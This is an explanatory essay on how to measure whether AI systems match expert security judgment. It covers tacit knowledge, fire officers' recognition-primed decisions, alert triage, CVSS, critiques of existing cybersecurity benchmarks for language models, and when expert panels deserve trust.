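# Measuring Whether AI Systems Match Expert Security Judgment

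## What security experts know that a checklist leaves out

Security work, in computing and elsewhere, involves many decisions that written rules only partly settle. Analysts decide whether to investigate an automatic warning, how urgently a company should fix a software flaw, or whether someone who has made a threat is likely to act on it. Organisations now give some of this work to AI systems. Most of these use a language model, a program that learns from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next and can therefore answer questions and summarise evidence. An agent is a language model that can also use tools, such as a search of log files, and that chooses each step based on the results of the last. Researchers compare these systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. A model may reproduce the security textbooks without error and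 still handle a real case badly, so anyone measuring its judgment first needs to know what skilled people bring to a case beyond textbook knowledge.

### A login at 3 a.m.

Suppose an administrator account at a London company logs in at 3 a.m. from a country where nobody has used it before, and the monitoring software raises an alert.

A written procedure for this alert might be about six lines long. The analyst checks the time and source address of the login, confirms that it passed multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides the password), and looks for the address on lists of known malicious machines. The analyst then phones the account's owner, disables the account if nobody answers within fifteen minutes, and files a record. These steps are sensible, and an analyst could follow them in their first week.

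An experienced analyst would take most of the same steps but base the decision on facts about this company on this night. Suppose the account's owner is on the on-call rota, flew to Singapore on Sunday, and has approval to move a database between 2 and 5 a.m. London time. The session comes from her company laptop and has accessed only that database, so the analyst closes the alert.

Without the database move, the hour is still not odd, because it is late morning in Singapore, but nothing explains why she needs administrator rights. If the account reaches only a test system, the analyst may leave the session open and watch it, since cutting it off would make her lose a morning's work and would warn any intruder. If the account can reach the backups and the directory that holds everyone's passwords, the analyst escalates at once and makes the phone call afterwards. A planned change can also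 hide an intruder. If the session starts to create new user accounts, which moving a database does not require, the approval is very weak evidence that the session is legitimate.

A good team would add steps to the procedure for checking the rota, travel and the list of approved changes. The analyst would then know where to look, but not how much weight to give an approved change against an unexplained new account. Each further condition also has its own exceptions.

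The case involves two kinds of knowledge. Checklist knowledge consists of facts, definitions and rules that someone can write down and apply regardless of the case, such as what multi-factor authentication is and how long to wait for an answer on the phone. Expert judgment is a skilled practitioner's decision on a particular case that written rules do not settle. Cues are the pieces of evidence that can influence that judgment, such as the odd hour or the approved change. An analyst exercises situational discretion by departing from a rule, ranking it below another or suspending it because of the facts of the case. Two examples are leaving the test-system session open beyond the fifteen-minute limit and disabling the account before trying the phone.

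### Knowing more than one can say

An analyst who thinks a session looks wrong may be able to say little afterwards about why. Skilled people rely partly on tacit knowledge, which shows in what they do but which they cannot fully put into words. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi started *The Tacit Dimension* from the observation that "we can know more than we can tell".

Polanyi had worked out the idea earlier, in *Tacit Knowing* (1962), using the example of a cyclist. She keeps her balance through many small movements, which she relies on while attending to the ride. She may not know what the movements are, or may be wrong about them, and still ride well. If she turned her full attention to them, she would wobble. He held that recognition works the same way. Medical students learn lists of symptoms from textbooks, but the lists are useless to them until they have learned at the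 bedside to recognize a disease in a patient, and their skill keeps growing with practice.

Tacit knowledge in this sense can later be put into words, at least in part. Polanyi granted that studying a skilled person's movements can identify some parts of the skill, and that this helps in training. But he argued that the person had the skill before anyone named its parts, and that a learner who receives the instructions still has to discover how to combine the parts. So an analyst who can say only that a login "felt off" may be responding to cues that someone else could later identify through interviews designed for the purpose. She may also be wrong, and her inability to explain the judgment is not evidence for it.

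### How experienced people decide quickly

The best-known account of such decisions comes from firefighting. Gary Klein, Roberta Calderwood and Anne Clinton-Cirocco interviewed 26 fire officers about 32 difficult incidents for their US Army study, *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (1988). The officers had an average of 23 years' service. The researchers broke the incidents into 156 decision points, where the officer could have done something else, and asked how the officer had chosen.

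The officers mostly denied having made any decisions, though the researchers had expected to hear about hard choices between options. At 127 of the 156 points, the officers had recognised a familiar type of situation and done what that type called for. They had weighed two or more options in fewer than 12% of cases. The recognition-primed decision model came from these interviews, and *Naturalistic Decision Making and Wildland Firefighting* (Klein, 1995) later laid it out in levels. Applied to the 3 a.m. login, the model works as follows.

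1. The analyst recognises a type of situation: an engineer doing planned work while travelling.
2. Recognition brings expectations with it. The session should stay inside the database and should end by 5 a.m. If something breaks an expectation, the analyst looks for a different story that fits the evidence.
3. One course of action comes to mind, here closing the alert, and the analyst runs it through in imagination. What could this account damage before anyone looked at it again?
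4. If the imagined result is bad, the analyst adjusts the plan, perhaps by closing the alert but setting a warning for any contact with the backups. Only if no adjustment works does the analyst drop the plan and think of another.

The first workable plan wins, and the analyst never lines up every option to find the best.

Broken expectations can matter more than any single cue. In one of the incidents, an officer led his crew into a burning house and sprayed what looked like the centre of the fire, but the water had little effect. The room was growing very hot yet was strangely quiet, and he ordered everyone out without knowing why. The floor collapsed within a minute because the real fire was in the basement. He credited a sixth sense. Klein and colleagues inferred that he had reacted to the mismatch, since heat, noise and the effect of water normally go together.

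In the same study, the researchers found no rule in their material that a complete novice could safely have applied without interpreting the surroundings. Every firefighter knows to leave a building when the roof is about to collapse, but it takes expertise to see that it is about to collapse. Similarly, "Escalate if the login is suspicious" only helps someone who can recognize a suspicious login.

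The evidence for the model has limits that matter for security. The officers were recalling events, sometimes years later. The interviewers often had to supply the alternatives themselves, and they had no formal check on whether two coders would classify a decision alike. They studied how officers decided but did not assess whether the decisions were correct. Their least typical case, an oil pumping station that burned for almost a week, suggests that the model fits familiar and urgent situations best. People openly compared options at 8 of its 22 decision points, against 10 of 134 in all the other incidents. Recognition can also mislead. When Klein looked through 25 poor decisions, lack of experience was the most common cause, but in some cases the person had all the information and explained away each clue. A security analyst could likewise attribute the country to travel, the hour to the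 time zone and the administrator rights to the approved change, and so miss an intruder.

### Three kinds of security work

Alert triage, as in the case of the 3 a.m. login, is deciding whether to close an automatic security warning or pass it on for investigation. *Supporting intrusion detection work practice* (Goodall, Lutters and Komlodi, 2009) gives the fullest description of how people do it. The researchers interviewed eleven analysts, sat in on two user groups, followed a specialist mailing list for a year and checked their findings in a survey of 54 practitioners. Some interviewees received thousands of alerts a day. In the paper's composite working day, an analyst arrives to find 38 alerts from the night and dismisses several immediately, because they report web server attacks on a machine with no web server and a Windows attack on a machine that runs Linux. These alerts describe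 the traffic accurately, but only someone who knows what runs on which machine can see that they are irrelevant. He then gives priority to an attack on the email server, partly because the company depends on that server every day.

In *Developing expertise for network intrusion detection* (2009), the same researchers distinguish general expertise in networks and security from situated expertise, which is specific to one environment and changes with it. In *Effects of cyber security knowledge on attack detection* (2015), Ben-Asher and Gonzalez found a similar division in an experiment with a simplified detection system. People with more security knowledge were better at picking out malicious events and raised fewer false alarms, but they also needed to know the particular network to decide whether a sequence of events was an attack. A test that withholds facts about the local environment therefore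 cannot show whether a model or a person would have used them well.

A severity rating grades how much harm a software flaw could do, usually on a scale from low to critical. The usual starting point is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), an open standard from FIRST, an international association of incident response teams. The scorer answers fixed questions about the flaw, such as whether an attacker can reach it over the internet or needs physical access to the machine, whether the attack requires a password or a user to click on something, and how badly it could expose data, alter it or make a system unavailable. The standard converts the answers into a score from 0 to 10. Scores below 4.0 are low, 4.0 to 6.9 are medium, 7.0 to 8.9 are high, and 9.0 or above are critical.

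A flaw's CVSS base score is the same wherever the software runs. A flaw with a score of 9.8 may be on a laboratory machine that has no network connection, while one with 6.5 is on the server that handles customers' payments, and a sensible team repairs the server's flaw first. CVSS has environmental metrics that let an organisation adjust the score to its own circumstances, and other metrics record whether attackers are already using the flaw. Someone still has to judge how much the payment server matters and how well the other defences would hold.

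The value of a safeguard depends on its context. *Decision Support for Cybersecurity Risk Assessment* (Hibshi and Breaux, 2017) describes an experiment in which participants rated short scenarios about online transactions while the researchers varied the network, the password and other protections. A strong password is a standard checklist item, but participants rated scenarios on public Wi-Fi as less than adequate even when the password was strong. The other protections began to affect their ratings only once the network was good enough. Most of the 174 people who answered the first survey were students, so the result is weak evidence about experienced experts. The researchers later turned such ratings into if-then rules for an automatic assessment system, and security analysts who compared its output with their own ratings found it reliable. This suggests that some of what looks like judgment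 can be written into a checklist once someone has worked out the conditions.

Threat assessment is judging whether a person, group or situation is likely to cause harm, and what to do about it. It covers more than computer security. An assessor might have to judge an employee who copies files in the week of an angry resignation, or a stranger who keeps writing to a politician. The same sentence in a letter can be an empty threat from one person and a plan from another, so the assessor asks what access the writer has, whether the letters are becoming more specific, and what has recently gone wrong in the writer's life. A checklist can name these cues, but the assessor has to weigh them together.

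### Experts and novices with the same diagrams

Hanan Hibshi, Travis Breaux, Maria Riaz and Laurie Williams tried to observe directly how experts and novices differ, in a series of interview studies between 2014 and 2016. For the first, *Towards a Framework to Measure Security Expertise in Requirements Analysis*, they recruited former practitioners and doctoral students, all working in security. Each participant looked for weaknesses in a short piece of code and in two network diagrams, the second an improved version of the first. The participant then judged whether the improved network met 15 written security requirements. The interviewer asked open questions about what the participant noticed and why it mattered.

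The team analysed the transcripts using situation awareness, a theory that the engineer Mica Endsley developed for people who operate complex systems. It has three levels: perceiving something, comprehending what it means, and projecting what may follow. Someone reading code might notice a database command (perception), see that nothing checks what users type before it reaches the command (comprehension), and foresee that an attacker could insert a command of their own (projection). They may then make a decision, such as adding the check. The researchers labelled each statement with its level and separately marked expressions of uncertainty, assumptions and questions. Two of them coded the transcripts independently, with a kappa of 0.65. Kappa measures how much two raters agree beyond what chance would produce, and 1 is perfect agreement.

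The team held nine interviews and reported two in detail. P3 had more than 15 years of hands-on experience. P5, the "novice", had almost ten years, with more of it in research.

| Statements | P3 | P5 |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | 50 | 19 |
| Comprehension | 69 | 5 |
| Projection | 32 | 3 |
| Decision | 41 | 10 |
| Uncertainty at any level | 23 | 46 |
| Assumptions | 11 | 2 |
| Questions to the interviewer | 18 | 5 |
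| Prompts from the interviewer | 93 | 17 |

The interviewer prompted P3 more than five times as often as P5, so the raw counts favor P3 and proportions are a fairer comparison. Excluding the prompts and the statements that fit no category, about half of P5's statements expressed uncertainty, compared with about a tenth of P3's.

Hibshi and colleagues also looked at what people did when information was missing. An expert in the pilot interviews noticed that the diagram showed no server to synchronize the machines' clocks. He knew that another machine on the network could do this by default, and assumed that whoever installed it had left the setting on. The pilot's novice responded to missing information by asking what software the machine had. P3 and P5 differed in a similar way, but the pattern rests on three short sequences of statements, and P3 asked more questions than P5 overall.

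The claim most often associated with this work is that experts rely more on prior knowledge than on checklists. All three studies start from this premise, including *Discovering Decision-Making Patterns for Security Novices and Experts* (2015) and *A grounded analysis of experts’ decision-making during security assessments* (2016), which both added data flow diagrams to the materials. The 2014 interviews support it indirectly. When the researchers asked participants to check the network against the list of requirements, the more experienced ones began to assess the list itself. They added missing requirements, questioned whether others were feasible and ranked some above others. They were using situational discretion, although the researchers did not measure how much of any decision came from the list and how much from memory.

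The first study also didn't test whether the experts were right. In *Risk Management and Information Assurance Decision Support* (2019), Hibshi and Breaux summarize the series by saying that experts showed better decision making through more confident patterns of situation awareness. But experts can be confident and wrong. The assumption about the clock setting was informed and probably true, but attackers exploit settings that everyone assumed somebody had checked, so P5 had good reason to want to see the actual configuration before judging. A fluent language model could easily pass a test that rewarded every confident assumption.

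### What checklists do well

Checklists are still useful, even to experts. Hibshi and colleagues point out that attackers keep succeeding through weaknesses such as unencrypted wireless networks and one administrator password used across many systems, even though the remedies are well documented. People also forget steps when they are tired, and a checklist means they don't have to rely on memory.

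Lists also cover areas that a specialist would miss. Hibshi and Breaux call security knowledge "stove-piped", meaning that an expert in networks may know little about databases. With a catalogue of controls such as the one from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the network expert has to look at the database anyway. The US Department of Defense treats those controls as a minimum and adds more for suppliers who want to work on classified networks. Written requirements also make audits possible, because an outsider can check whether a company encrypts its backups far more easily than whether its analysts have good instincts. Explicit steps give trainees something to do before they can recognise much, and a vocabulary for asking why a senior colleague did something different. On some tasks, a fixed rule predicts outcomes better than experienced professionals do.

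The analyst who closes the alert because the engineer is in Singapore should still confirm that the login passed multi-factor authentication. The travel and the approved change make an innocent explanation likely, but someone who had stolen her password could have read about both in her email.

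## What existing security benchmarks test

A benchmark could use the 3 a.m. login in several ways. It could have the model explain what multi-factor authentication is, have it choose among four responses to a description of the login, or give it the company's logs and let it decide what to do. Each version would produce a "security" score, but the first requires only textbook knowledge. Five questions help distinguish tests of expert judgment from tests of checklist knowledge.

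1. Does the test supply the evidence, or must the model find it? The analyst had to think of checking the on-call rota.
2. Is there one right answer, and who set it?
3. Does the right answer change when local facts change? The analyst could close the alert only because someone had approved the database move.
4. May the model decline to answer, ask for more information or escalate?
5. How well does a simple rule score?

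Answering the last question requires a simple-rule baseline, the score a short fixed rule gets on the same test. If 95 of a test's 100 alerts are false alarms, a rule that closes every alert scores 95% while missing every attack, so a model that scores 94% has done worse on the test than this rule.

A benchmark that does badly on all five may still be a good test of what a model knows, but a buyer who wants to hand alert triage to a model needs different information.

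### Is the evidence supplied?

*The Digital Cybersecurity Expert* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) presents CSEBenchmark, the largest of the knowledge exams, which gives the model only the question. The benchmark covers 345 knowledge points drawn from three public study guides for people entering the field. A language model wrote its 11,050 four-option questions from textbooks, websites and manuals. Practitioners labelled 121 of the points factual (to memorise), 136 conceptual (to understand) and 88 procedural (to practise). The procedural points account for 8,004 of the questions and cover skills such as using Wireshark, a program that records network traffic, but the model only chooses among four descriptions and never runs the program.

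*CyberCertBench* (Keppler, Elbez and Hagenmeyer, April 2026) has the same format. Its 437 questions come from websites where people share material from professional certification exams. Of these, 200 cover Cisco networking, 141 cover the products of the security company Fortinet, 43 cover the security of industrial control systems, and 53 cover ISA/IEC 62443, a series of standards for such systems. The researchers do not publish the full questions but describe some, including one on which activities belong to the "assess" phase of the security lifecycle in ISA/IEC 62443.

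CTIBench, which researchers at the Rochester Institute of Technology released in 2024, tests threat intelligence, meaning knowledge of attackers and their methods. Stanford AIMS Lab's *CTIBench* page lists 5,483 items of four types: answering multiple-choice questions, matching a software flaw to a type of weakness, working out a flaw's CVSS base score, and naming the group behind an attack. One scoring item describes a flaw that could let someone who already has system privileges on a device make it unavailable. The model must use the description to answer the eight CVSS base questions.

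In *CyberSOCEval*, a project of Meta and the security company CrowdStrike, Deason, Bali and colleagues (2025) ran malicious programs on an isolated machine and recorded what the programs did. The model reads a record, which can exceed 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), and answers a question with up to ten options. Several options may be correct, and the model scores only if it selects every correct option and no others. This set has 609 questions, and a second set has 588 questions on 45 threat intelligence reports.

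In the paper's shortened example, a program called invoice_scanner.exe starts several others and contacts an outside address. One question is how to begin checking whether attackers control that address, and the options include examining the machine's memory and looking up which website names have pointed to the address. Another is which Windows function best indicates that a program is inserting code into another program. Anyone who knows Windows malware could answer this second question without opening the record.

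Only *ExCyTIn-Bench* (Wu, Velazco and colleagues, 2025) makes the model search for the answer. It simulates eight known attacks on a fictional company and stores the logs in 57 database tables. An agent receives an alert, some details and one of 589 test questions, and has up to 25 steps to find the answer by querying the database. It is not given a description of the tables. In one example, the answer is an account's security identifier, a code that Windows uses for each account. The reference solution finds the user's ID and uses it to look up the code. The agent took a longer route through sign-in and email logs and still found the correct answer.

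The database includes alerts that other software has already raised, which help the agent. With all the tables, OpenAI's GPT-4o earned an average reward of 0.260 out of 1. With only the alerts it earned 0.459. Wu and colleagues had built the questions from those alerts, so the ordinary logs mostly hindered the agent. Without the alerts it earned 0.213, which suggests that an attack that triggers no alerts would be harder to investigate.

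These benchmarks also give the model a question to answer, so it doesn't have to choose one. SentinelLABS, the research team of the security company SentinelOne, argues in *LLMs in the SOC (Part 1)* that the hardest part of the work is deciding what to ask, what data to pull and what to ignore. The team reviewed ExCyTIn-Bench, CyberSOCEval and CTIBench and found that all three leave out most of this. ALERT-BENCH and SIABENCH come closer to a live investigation.

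### Who decides what is right?

A test's reference answer is the one it counts as right. In CSEBenchmark, that answer comes from a text. One question asks which extra measure would make a system with local authentication (one that checks passwords itself) more secure. The options are SSL (which encrypts connections), centralised user management, cloud-based authentication and weaker passwords. The reference answer is SSL. An administrator of 500 laptops might well prefer centralised management, but the benchmark marks that as wrong.

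Wang and colleagues had people with security expertise answer all 11,468 draft questions without seeing the source texts, and a senior expert reviewed the disagreements. The reviewers found problems in 1,726 drafts, including 384 with a wrong reference answer and 298 with more than one correct option. The team repaired most of these drafts and removed the rest. This kind of review catches factual errors, but in a four-option format, one answer still has to count as right for everybody.

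Sometimes the reference answer depends on the wording of a source. One CTIBench question is which strategy aims to create a list of allowed inputs. All five models on Stanford AIMS Lab's page chose "use canonicalized data", which means converting input to a standard form. The reference answer is "assume all input is malicious", the sentence that opens the usual advice on allowed lists in a public catalogue of software weaknesses. A practitioner who regularly builds such lists could still get the question wrong.

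ExCyTIn-Bench has firmer answers because its questions are about what happened. For example, an account has one security identifier, which the logs contain. Good analysts may disagree, however, about what the company should do about the account. Deason and colleagues left incident response and alert triage for future work, partly because the "correct" priority is subjective and partly because it is difficult to give a model a realistic and complete picture of a business.

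### Do local facts matter?

One way to check is to take an item, change one fact about the organisation and see whether the reference answer should change. Most items in the five benchmarks would keep the same answer. The phases of ISA/IEC 62443 are the same in every factory, and by design, a CVSS base score does not depend on where the software runs. In ExCyTIn-Bench, the account's identifier stays the same whether or not its owner had permission to log in.

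None of the five benchmarks includes two versions of the same case where changing a fact about the organisation reverses the right decision. A model could therefore lose very few points while ignoring everything specific to an organisation except the log entries it needs to look up.

### May the model decline?

All five benchmarks give no credit to a model that declines to answer, which encourages guessing. A model that has no idea which of four options is right earns a quarter of a point on average by guessing and nothing by admitting that it doesn't know. Guessing is a bad way for an analyst to decide whether to close an alert, since one wrongly closed alert can do far more harm than several unnecessary escalations.

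ExCyTIn-Bench lets the agent keep looking until it runs out of steps, which is closer to practice. It also gives partial credit for a wrong final answer that includes findings from the reference path. The finding from the step just before the answer earns 0.4, and findings from earlier steps earn 0.16, 0.064 and so on. But it gives no credit for reporting that the evidence is insufficient, or for passing the case to a colleague with a clear account of what is missing.

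### What would a simple rule score?

In *Inside the AI Showdown Challenge by RSAC Labs*, Sanchez reports that players in a timed quiz at a 2025 security conference often chose "multi-factor authentication" when it was an option, because they knew it was good practice. This rule of thumb works fairly well on many security exams and doesn't require understanding the question.

CSEBenchmark has a strong defence against guessing. Wang and colleagues put the right answer in each of the four positions and asked every version five times, and the model had to be right every time. A model that always chose B would score zero. A model could still score by choosing "multi-factor authentication" whenever it was an option, because moving an answer doesn't change its wording.

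Deason and colleagues calculated that random guessing would score about 0.63% on the malware questions and 1.7% on the threat intelligence questions. The models they tested did far better, but these chance scores are so low that a simple rule, such as "select every option that names something in the log", would be a more informative comparison.

To make a harder version of CyberCertBench, Keppler and colleagues removed every question that at least two of three very small models answered correctly, which eliminated half of the 437 questions. In ExCyTIn-Bench, one version of the instructions added advice to use the alert tables as a reference. This raised GPT-4o mini's score from 0.165 to 0.290, above the 0.260 that the much larger GPT-4o scored without the advice. Some of what looks like skill at investigation may therefore be knowledge of which table to open.

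### Scores and the "expert level"

The table gives the best results from the benchmarks' own papers and, for CTIBench, from Stanford AIMS Lab.

| Benchmark | Questions | Best score | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSEBenchmark | 11,050 | 85.4% | GPT-4o |
| CyberCertBench, Cisco | 200 | 91.5% | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| CyberCertBench, industrial systems | 43 | 88.4% | GPT-5 and two others |
| CyberCertBench, ISA/IEC 62443 | 53 | 81.1% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
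| CyberCertBench, Fortinet products | 141 | 62.4% | Claude 4.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek v3 |
| CTIBench | 5,483 | 61.9% | GPT-4 Turbo |
| CyberSOCEval, malware | 609 | about 34% | Best of the 2025 models tested |
| CyberSOCEval, threat intelligence | 588 | about 53% | Best of the 2025 models tested |
| ExCyTIn-Bench | 589 | 0.606 (average reward) | Claude Opus 4.5 |

The ExCyTIn-Bench figure includes partial credit, so the share of questions that Claude Opus 4.5 answered correctly is probably somewhat lower than 60%. The CyberSOCEval threat intelligence figure is for reports supplied as images, and models gained 5 to 10 points when they received the text.

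These numbers go out of date quickly. SentinelLABS quotes a best reward of 0.368 from an earlier version of the ExCyTIn-Bench paper. Its malware figures for CyberSOCEval are also out of date, because the researchers later corrected a bug in their code. None of the results in the table covers the leading models of late 2026. Some of those models appear in Vals AI's *CyberBench v1.1* (2026), which ranks models on finding and patching security bugs. In November, GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon both scored about 78%, and the top model scored 80%. CyberBench tests a different skill, but these high scores are a good reason not to call any of the five benchmarks hard based on a 2025 score.

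Keppler and colleagues conclude that the best models reach human expert level in general networking and IT security. They define expert level as a score of 80%, a typical pass mark for certification exams, and describe it as the minimum competence expected of a certified professional. They did not test any people. CSEBenchmark counts a model as an expert on a knowledge point only if it answers every question about that point correctly. At least one of the 12 models met this standard on 241 of the 345 points. It is unknown how many working experts would meet it.

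Models do worse as questions become more specialised. GPT-5 scored 97.5% on a general set of 80 questions, 85.5% on Cisco, 69.8% on ISA/IEC 62443 and 53.2% on Fortinet products. The decline has more to do with the level of detail than with the industrial subject matter, because GPT-5 also scored 88.4% on the general concepts of industrial security. Results on the small sets need some caution, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the only model to pass on ISA/IEC 62443 but beat its successor, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, by four questions. The drop on the Fortinet questions also reflects missing product knowledge, which a model with access to the manual might be able to look up.

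CSEBenchmark shows a similar pattern. GPT-4o scored about 95% on both factual and conceptual questions but 82% on procedural ones. The weakest areas for all models were mostly specialist tools and unusual commands.

When people do take these tests, models usually score higher. RSAC's *Human Experts Can’t Beat Most LLMs at a Cybersecurity Knowledge Competition* describes the conference quiz, in which 279 attendees gave 2,439 answers to questions from a set of 625. People got nearly 33% wrong. Only three of 39 models did worse, and the models outscored people in all 21 topics. The players were volunteers who lost points for slow answers, so the result probably understates what experts can do at their desks.

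The models' accuracy dropped substantially when RSAC asked the same questions without answer options. Recognising an answer is easier than producing one, for both models and people. But the account doesn't include the size of the drop or any open-ended results for people, whose accuracy might have dropped just as far. Open-ended answers are also harder to mark, since a sensible reply may differ from the reference answer.

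A smaller comparison in *SECURE* (2024) raises doubts about whether such tests detect professional experience. Seven doctoral students averaged 77.3% on 75 security questions, while seven industry professionals averaged 72.2%. The language models beat the human average. The groups are too small to show that students know more, but a test of judgment gained through practice should favour the professionals.

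### Does knowledge predict judgment?

Knowledge scores may still be useful, because an analyst who doesn't know what a directory server does can't judge how bad it is that an intruder has reached one. Knowledge tests are also cheap and easy to repeat, and they cover far more topics than realistic cases could. If models that know more also investigate better, a company could choose a model from its exam results without testing it on realistic cases.

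The published scores give this some support. Six models appear under the same names in both CyberCertBench and ExCyTIn-Bench, and the linear correlation between their Cisco scores and investigation rewards is about 0.76. The correlation falls to about 0.44 without Claude 4.5 Sonnet, which was the best of the six on both. GPT-4o beat Llama 4 Maverick by nine points on the Cisco questions, but the two earned almost the same investigation reward.

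Even a strong correlation would not show that the two tests measure the same ability. Among children, shoe size correlates with reading ability because both increase with age. Similarly, newer and larger models tend to be better at many things, including recall, writing code and following instructions, so almost any two tests will rank a weak old model below a strong new one. In ExCyTIn-Bench, reward correlated at 0.86 with the share of a model's database queries that worked. An agent that can't write a valid query will find very little, but writing one is neither security knowledge nor judgment about a case.

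Wang and colleagues gave four of their models three existing tests, which allows a more direct check. One test, CTI-RCM, is the part of CTIBench in which models match flaws to types of weakness. In the other two, models try to find flaws in code.

| Model | CSEBenchmark score | Errors on CTI-RCM (1,000 cases) | Errors on VulDetectBench (1,000 cases) | Errors on SecLLMHolmes (120 cases) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
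| GPT-4o | 85.4% | 248 | 405 | 73 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 80.0% | 350 | 439 | 66 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.3% | 434 | 373 | 59 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 53.0% | 758 | 495 | 65 |

Models with higher knowledge scores made fewer errors on CTI-RCM, which depends heavily on knowledge of a catalogue. The second-smallest model did best on both code tests, and the model with the highest knowledge scores did worst on SecLLMHolmes. Four models are too few to establish a general pattern, and three of them come from one family. Still, a buyer who relied on the knowledge scores would have chosen badly for two of the three tasks.

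The same experiment offers evidence that knowledge helps. The researchers took the cases each model had got wrong and asked again, adding question-and-answer pairs on topics where the model was weak. Every model corrected some of its errors on every test, and Llama 3.1 8B went from 373 errors on VulDetectBench to 59. But the researchers retested only the wrong answers, so they could not see how many right answers the extra text might have made wrong. They also did not compare the results with those from adding irrelevant text, which might have made the models change some answers too.

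Other tests suggest that a model can have security knowledge and fail to use it. Black Hat MEA's *Why AI isn’t ready to replace cybersecurity jobs* describes an experiment in which the security company Simbian had 11 models search Windows records for signs of an attack. No model met the passing standard, which was to find more than half of the malicious events for every type of attacker tactic in the test. The article points out that a model may be able to explain a well-known attack tool and still miss its traces among 100,000 records. eSecurity Planet's *BSides 2026* reports that when models attacked practice websites, many failures came from carrying out the steps, and the models often had the knowledge they needed. Neither result isolates judgment, because an agent can also fail by searching badly.

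A fairer test of the argument would hold knowledge constant. Researchers could give several models with the same exam score the 3 a.m. login twice, once with the approved database move and once without it. If the exam measured judgment, those models would be about equally good at changing their decision between the two cases.

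## Choosing the experts and measuring how far they agree

To score a model on the two versions of the 3 a.m. login, someone has to determine the right decision in each. Sometimes later events reveal it, such as when the session turns out to belong to an intruder. More often nobody finds out for certain, so the test has to rely on an expert panel, a group of practitioners whose answers serve as the standard. This only makes sense if the practitioners are good at the task, and researchers studying other professions have often found that practitioners were less skilled than hoped.

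### The case against experts

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared predictions by professionals, mostly clinical psychologists, with predictions from simple statistical formulas. The predicted outcomes ranged from academic success to violence. The formulas used only part of the information the clinicians had, yet they were more accurate in almost every study. Meehl thought clinicians concentrated on the person in front of them and neglected the base rate, which is how common the outcome is among people in general.

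Experts are also inconsistent. In 1970 Lewis Goldberg had 29 clinicians judge from personality test profiles whether patients were psychotic or neurotic, and he built a statistical model of each clinician's judgments. On new cases, the models were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated. Each model was based only on its clinician's judgments of the profiles, but it applied the same weights every time.

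In 2000, William Grove and colleagues collected 136 comparisons between clinicians and mechanical prediction, which follows a fixed procedure. Most came from psychology and medicine. Mechanical prediction did better in 63, clinicians did better in 8, and the other 65 showed no real difference. Meehl's 1996 preface, which Pollock quotes in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, describes the later studies as agreeing "overwhelmingly" with his early ones. That is a little strong when nearly half of the comparisons were ties, although a formula that only ties with a clinician is still cheaper and isn't affected by fatigue.

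Clinicians do better in some work, such as diagnosis. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015) found that rules were rarely superior to doctors' judgment. A rule that missed fewer sick patients generally raised more false alarms, and no rule improved on the doctors in both respects. Diagnosis is about a patient's present condition, whereas many of the studies in Grove's collection were about what somebody would do months or years later. Alert triage resembles diagnosis because the analyst is judging whether an intruder is in the network now. Threat assessment is closer to the predictions that Meehl studied.

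If a simple rule beats the experts at a security task, a model that agrees closely with them also reproduces their mistakes. Where real outcomes are known, evaluators should therefore test the expert panel as well as the model, and report the panel's score next to the simple-rule baseline.

### When intuition deserves trust

Daniel Kahneman studied errors of judgment, and Gary Klein studied fire officers who decided well without comparing options. After several years of trying to work out where they disagreed, they agreed in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) that skilled intuition requires two things: an environment regular enough to offer valid cues, and a real chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Nobody can learn to forecast politics decades ahead in this way, but an experienced nurse can spot an infection in a newborn before a blood test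 does, because infections produce early signs and the test result soon follows.

Feedback can also mislead. The paper repeats the story of an early twentieth-century physician who seemed able to sense which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue, but he didn't wash his hands between patients, so he infected them and made his own predictions come true.

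An expert's confidence doesn't indicate whether the conditions hold, because a wrong intuition feels the same as a right one. Professionals can also be skilled at some of their tasks and not others, which Kahneman and Klein call fractionated expertise. Auditors, for example, may be good at judging accounts receivable but much worse at judging signs of fraud.

Alert triage partly meets the conditions. Analysts see many alerts, and many have recurring causes, such as backups and badly configured software. But the feedback is uneven. If an analyst escalates a false alarm, a colleague usually says so within a day or two, whereas if the analyst wrongly closes an alert, the intruder may stay hidden for months, and perhaps no one will connect the breach to that alert. Analysts can therefore become very good at recognising harmless activity while learning little about what they miss. Attackers also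 change their methods, so some cues stop being useful.

How much a panel's severity ratings deserve trust depends largely on what they are supposed to predict. Someone who reproduces attacks in a laboratory learns within hours whether a flaw is hard to exploit. Someone who rates how badly the same flaw would hurt a hospital may never learn whether the rating was right, because the hospital installs the update and no attack follows. A panel could therefore deserve trust when it rates how hard a flaw is to exploit, but very little when it rates how much harm the flaw would cause.

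Threat assessment of rare attacks is the furthest from meeting the conditions. An assessor may go an entire career without seeing one of the letter writers attack anybody. Intervening also hides what the writer would otherwise have done. If the police visit the writer and no attack follows, the visit may have prevented one, or the writer may never have intended one. The assessor can easily count either case as a success.

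None of this means that a formula should replace the experts. Algorithms most clearly outperform people where cues are weak, because they use weak cues consistently, and where cues are so reliable that people fail mainly through lapses of attention. But Kahneman and Klein also list the requirements for building an algorithm: the right variables, a measurable outcome, many similar cases, enough benefit to justify the cost, and conditions that won't soon make it obsolete. A company could probably meet these requirements for its most common false alarms, but it could not meet them for attacks on its chief executive.

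### A compromise from violence risk assessment

Psychologists and psychiatrists who advise courts and hospitals on whether someone is likely to be violent have argued for decades about whether to use formulas. Many now use structured professional judgment, in which the assessor must consider every factor on a written list and then judge the overall risk. The HCR-20, one of the best-known tools of this kind, has ten items about the person's history, five about their current condition and five about their future circumstances. The assessor looks for evidence on each item, considers how much it matters for this person, and rates the risk as low, moderate or high. The assessor doesn't calculate the rating with a formula, so a man with few of the listed factors can still be rated high risk if he has chosen a victim and bought a gun.

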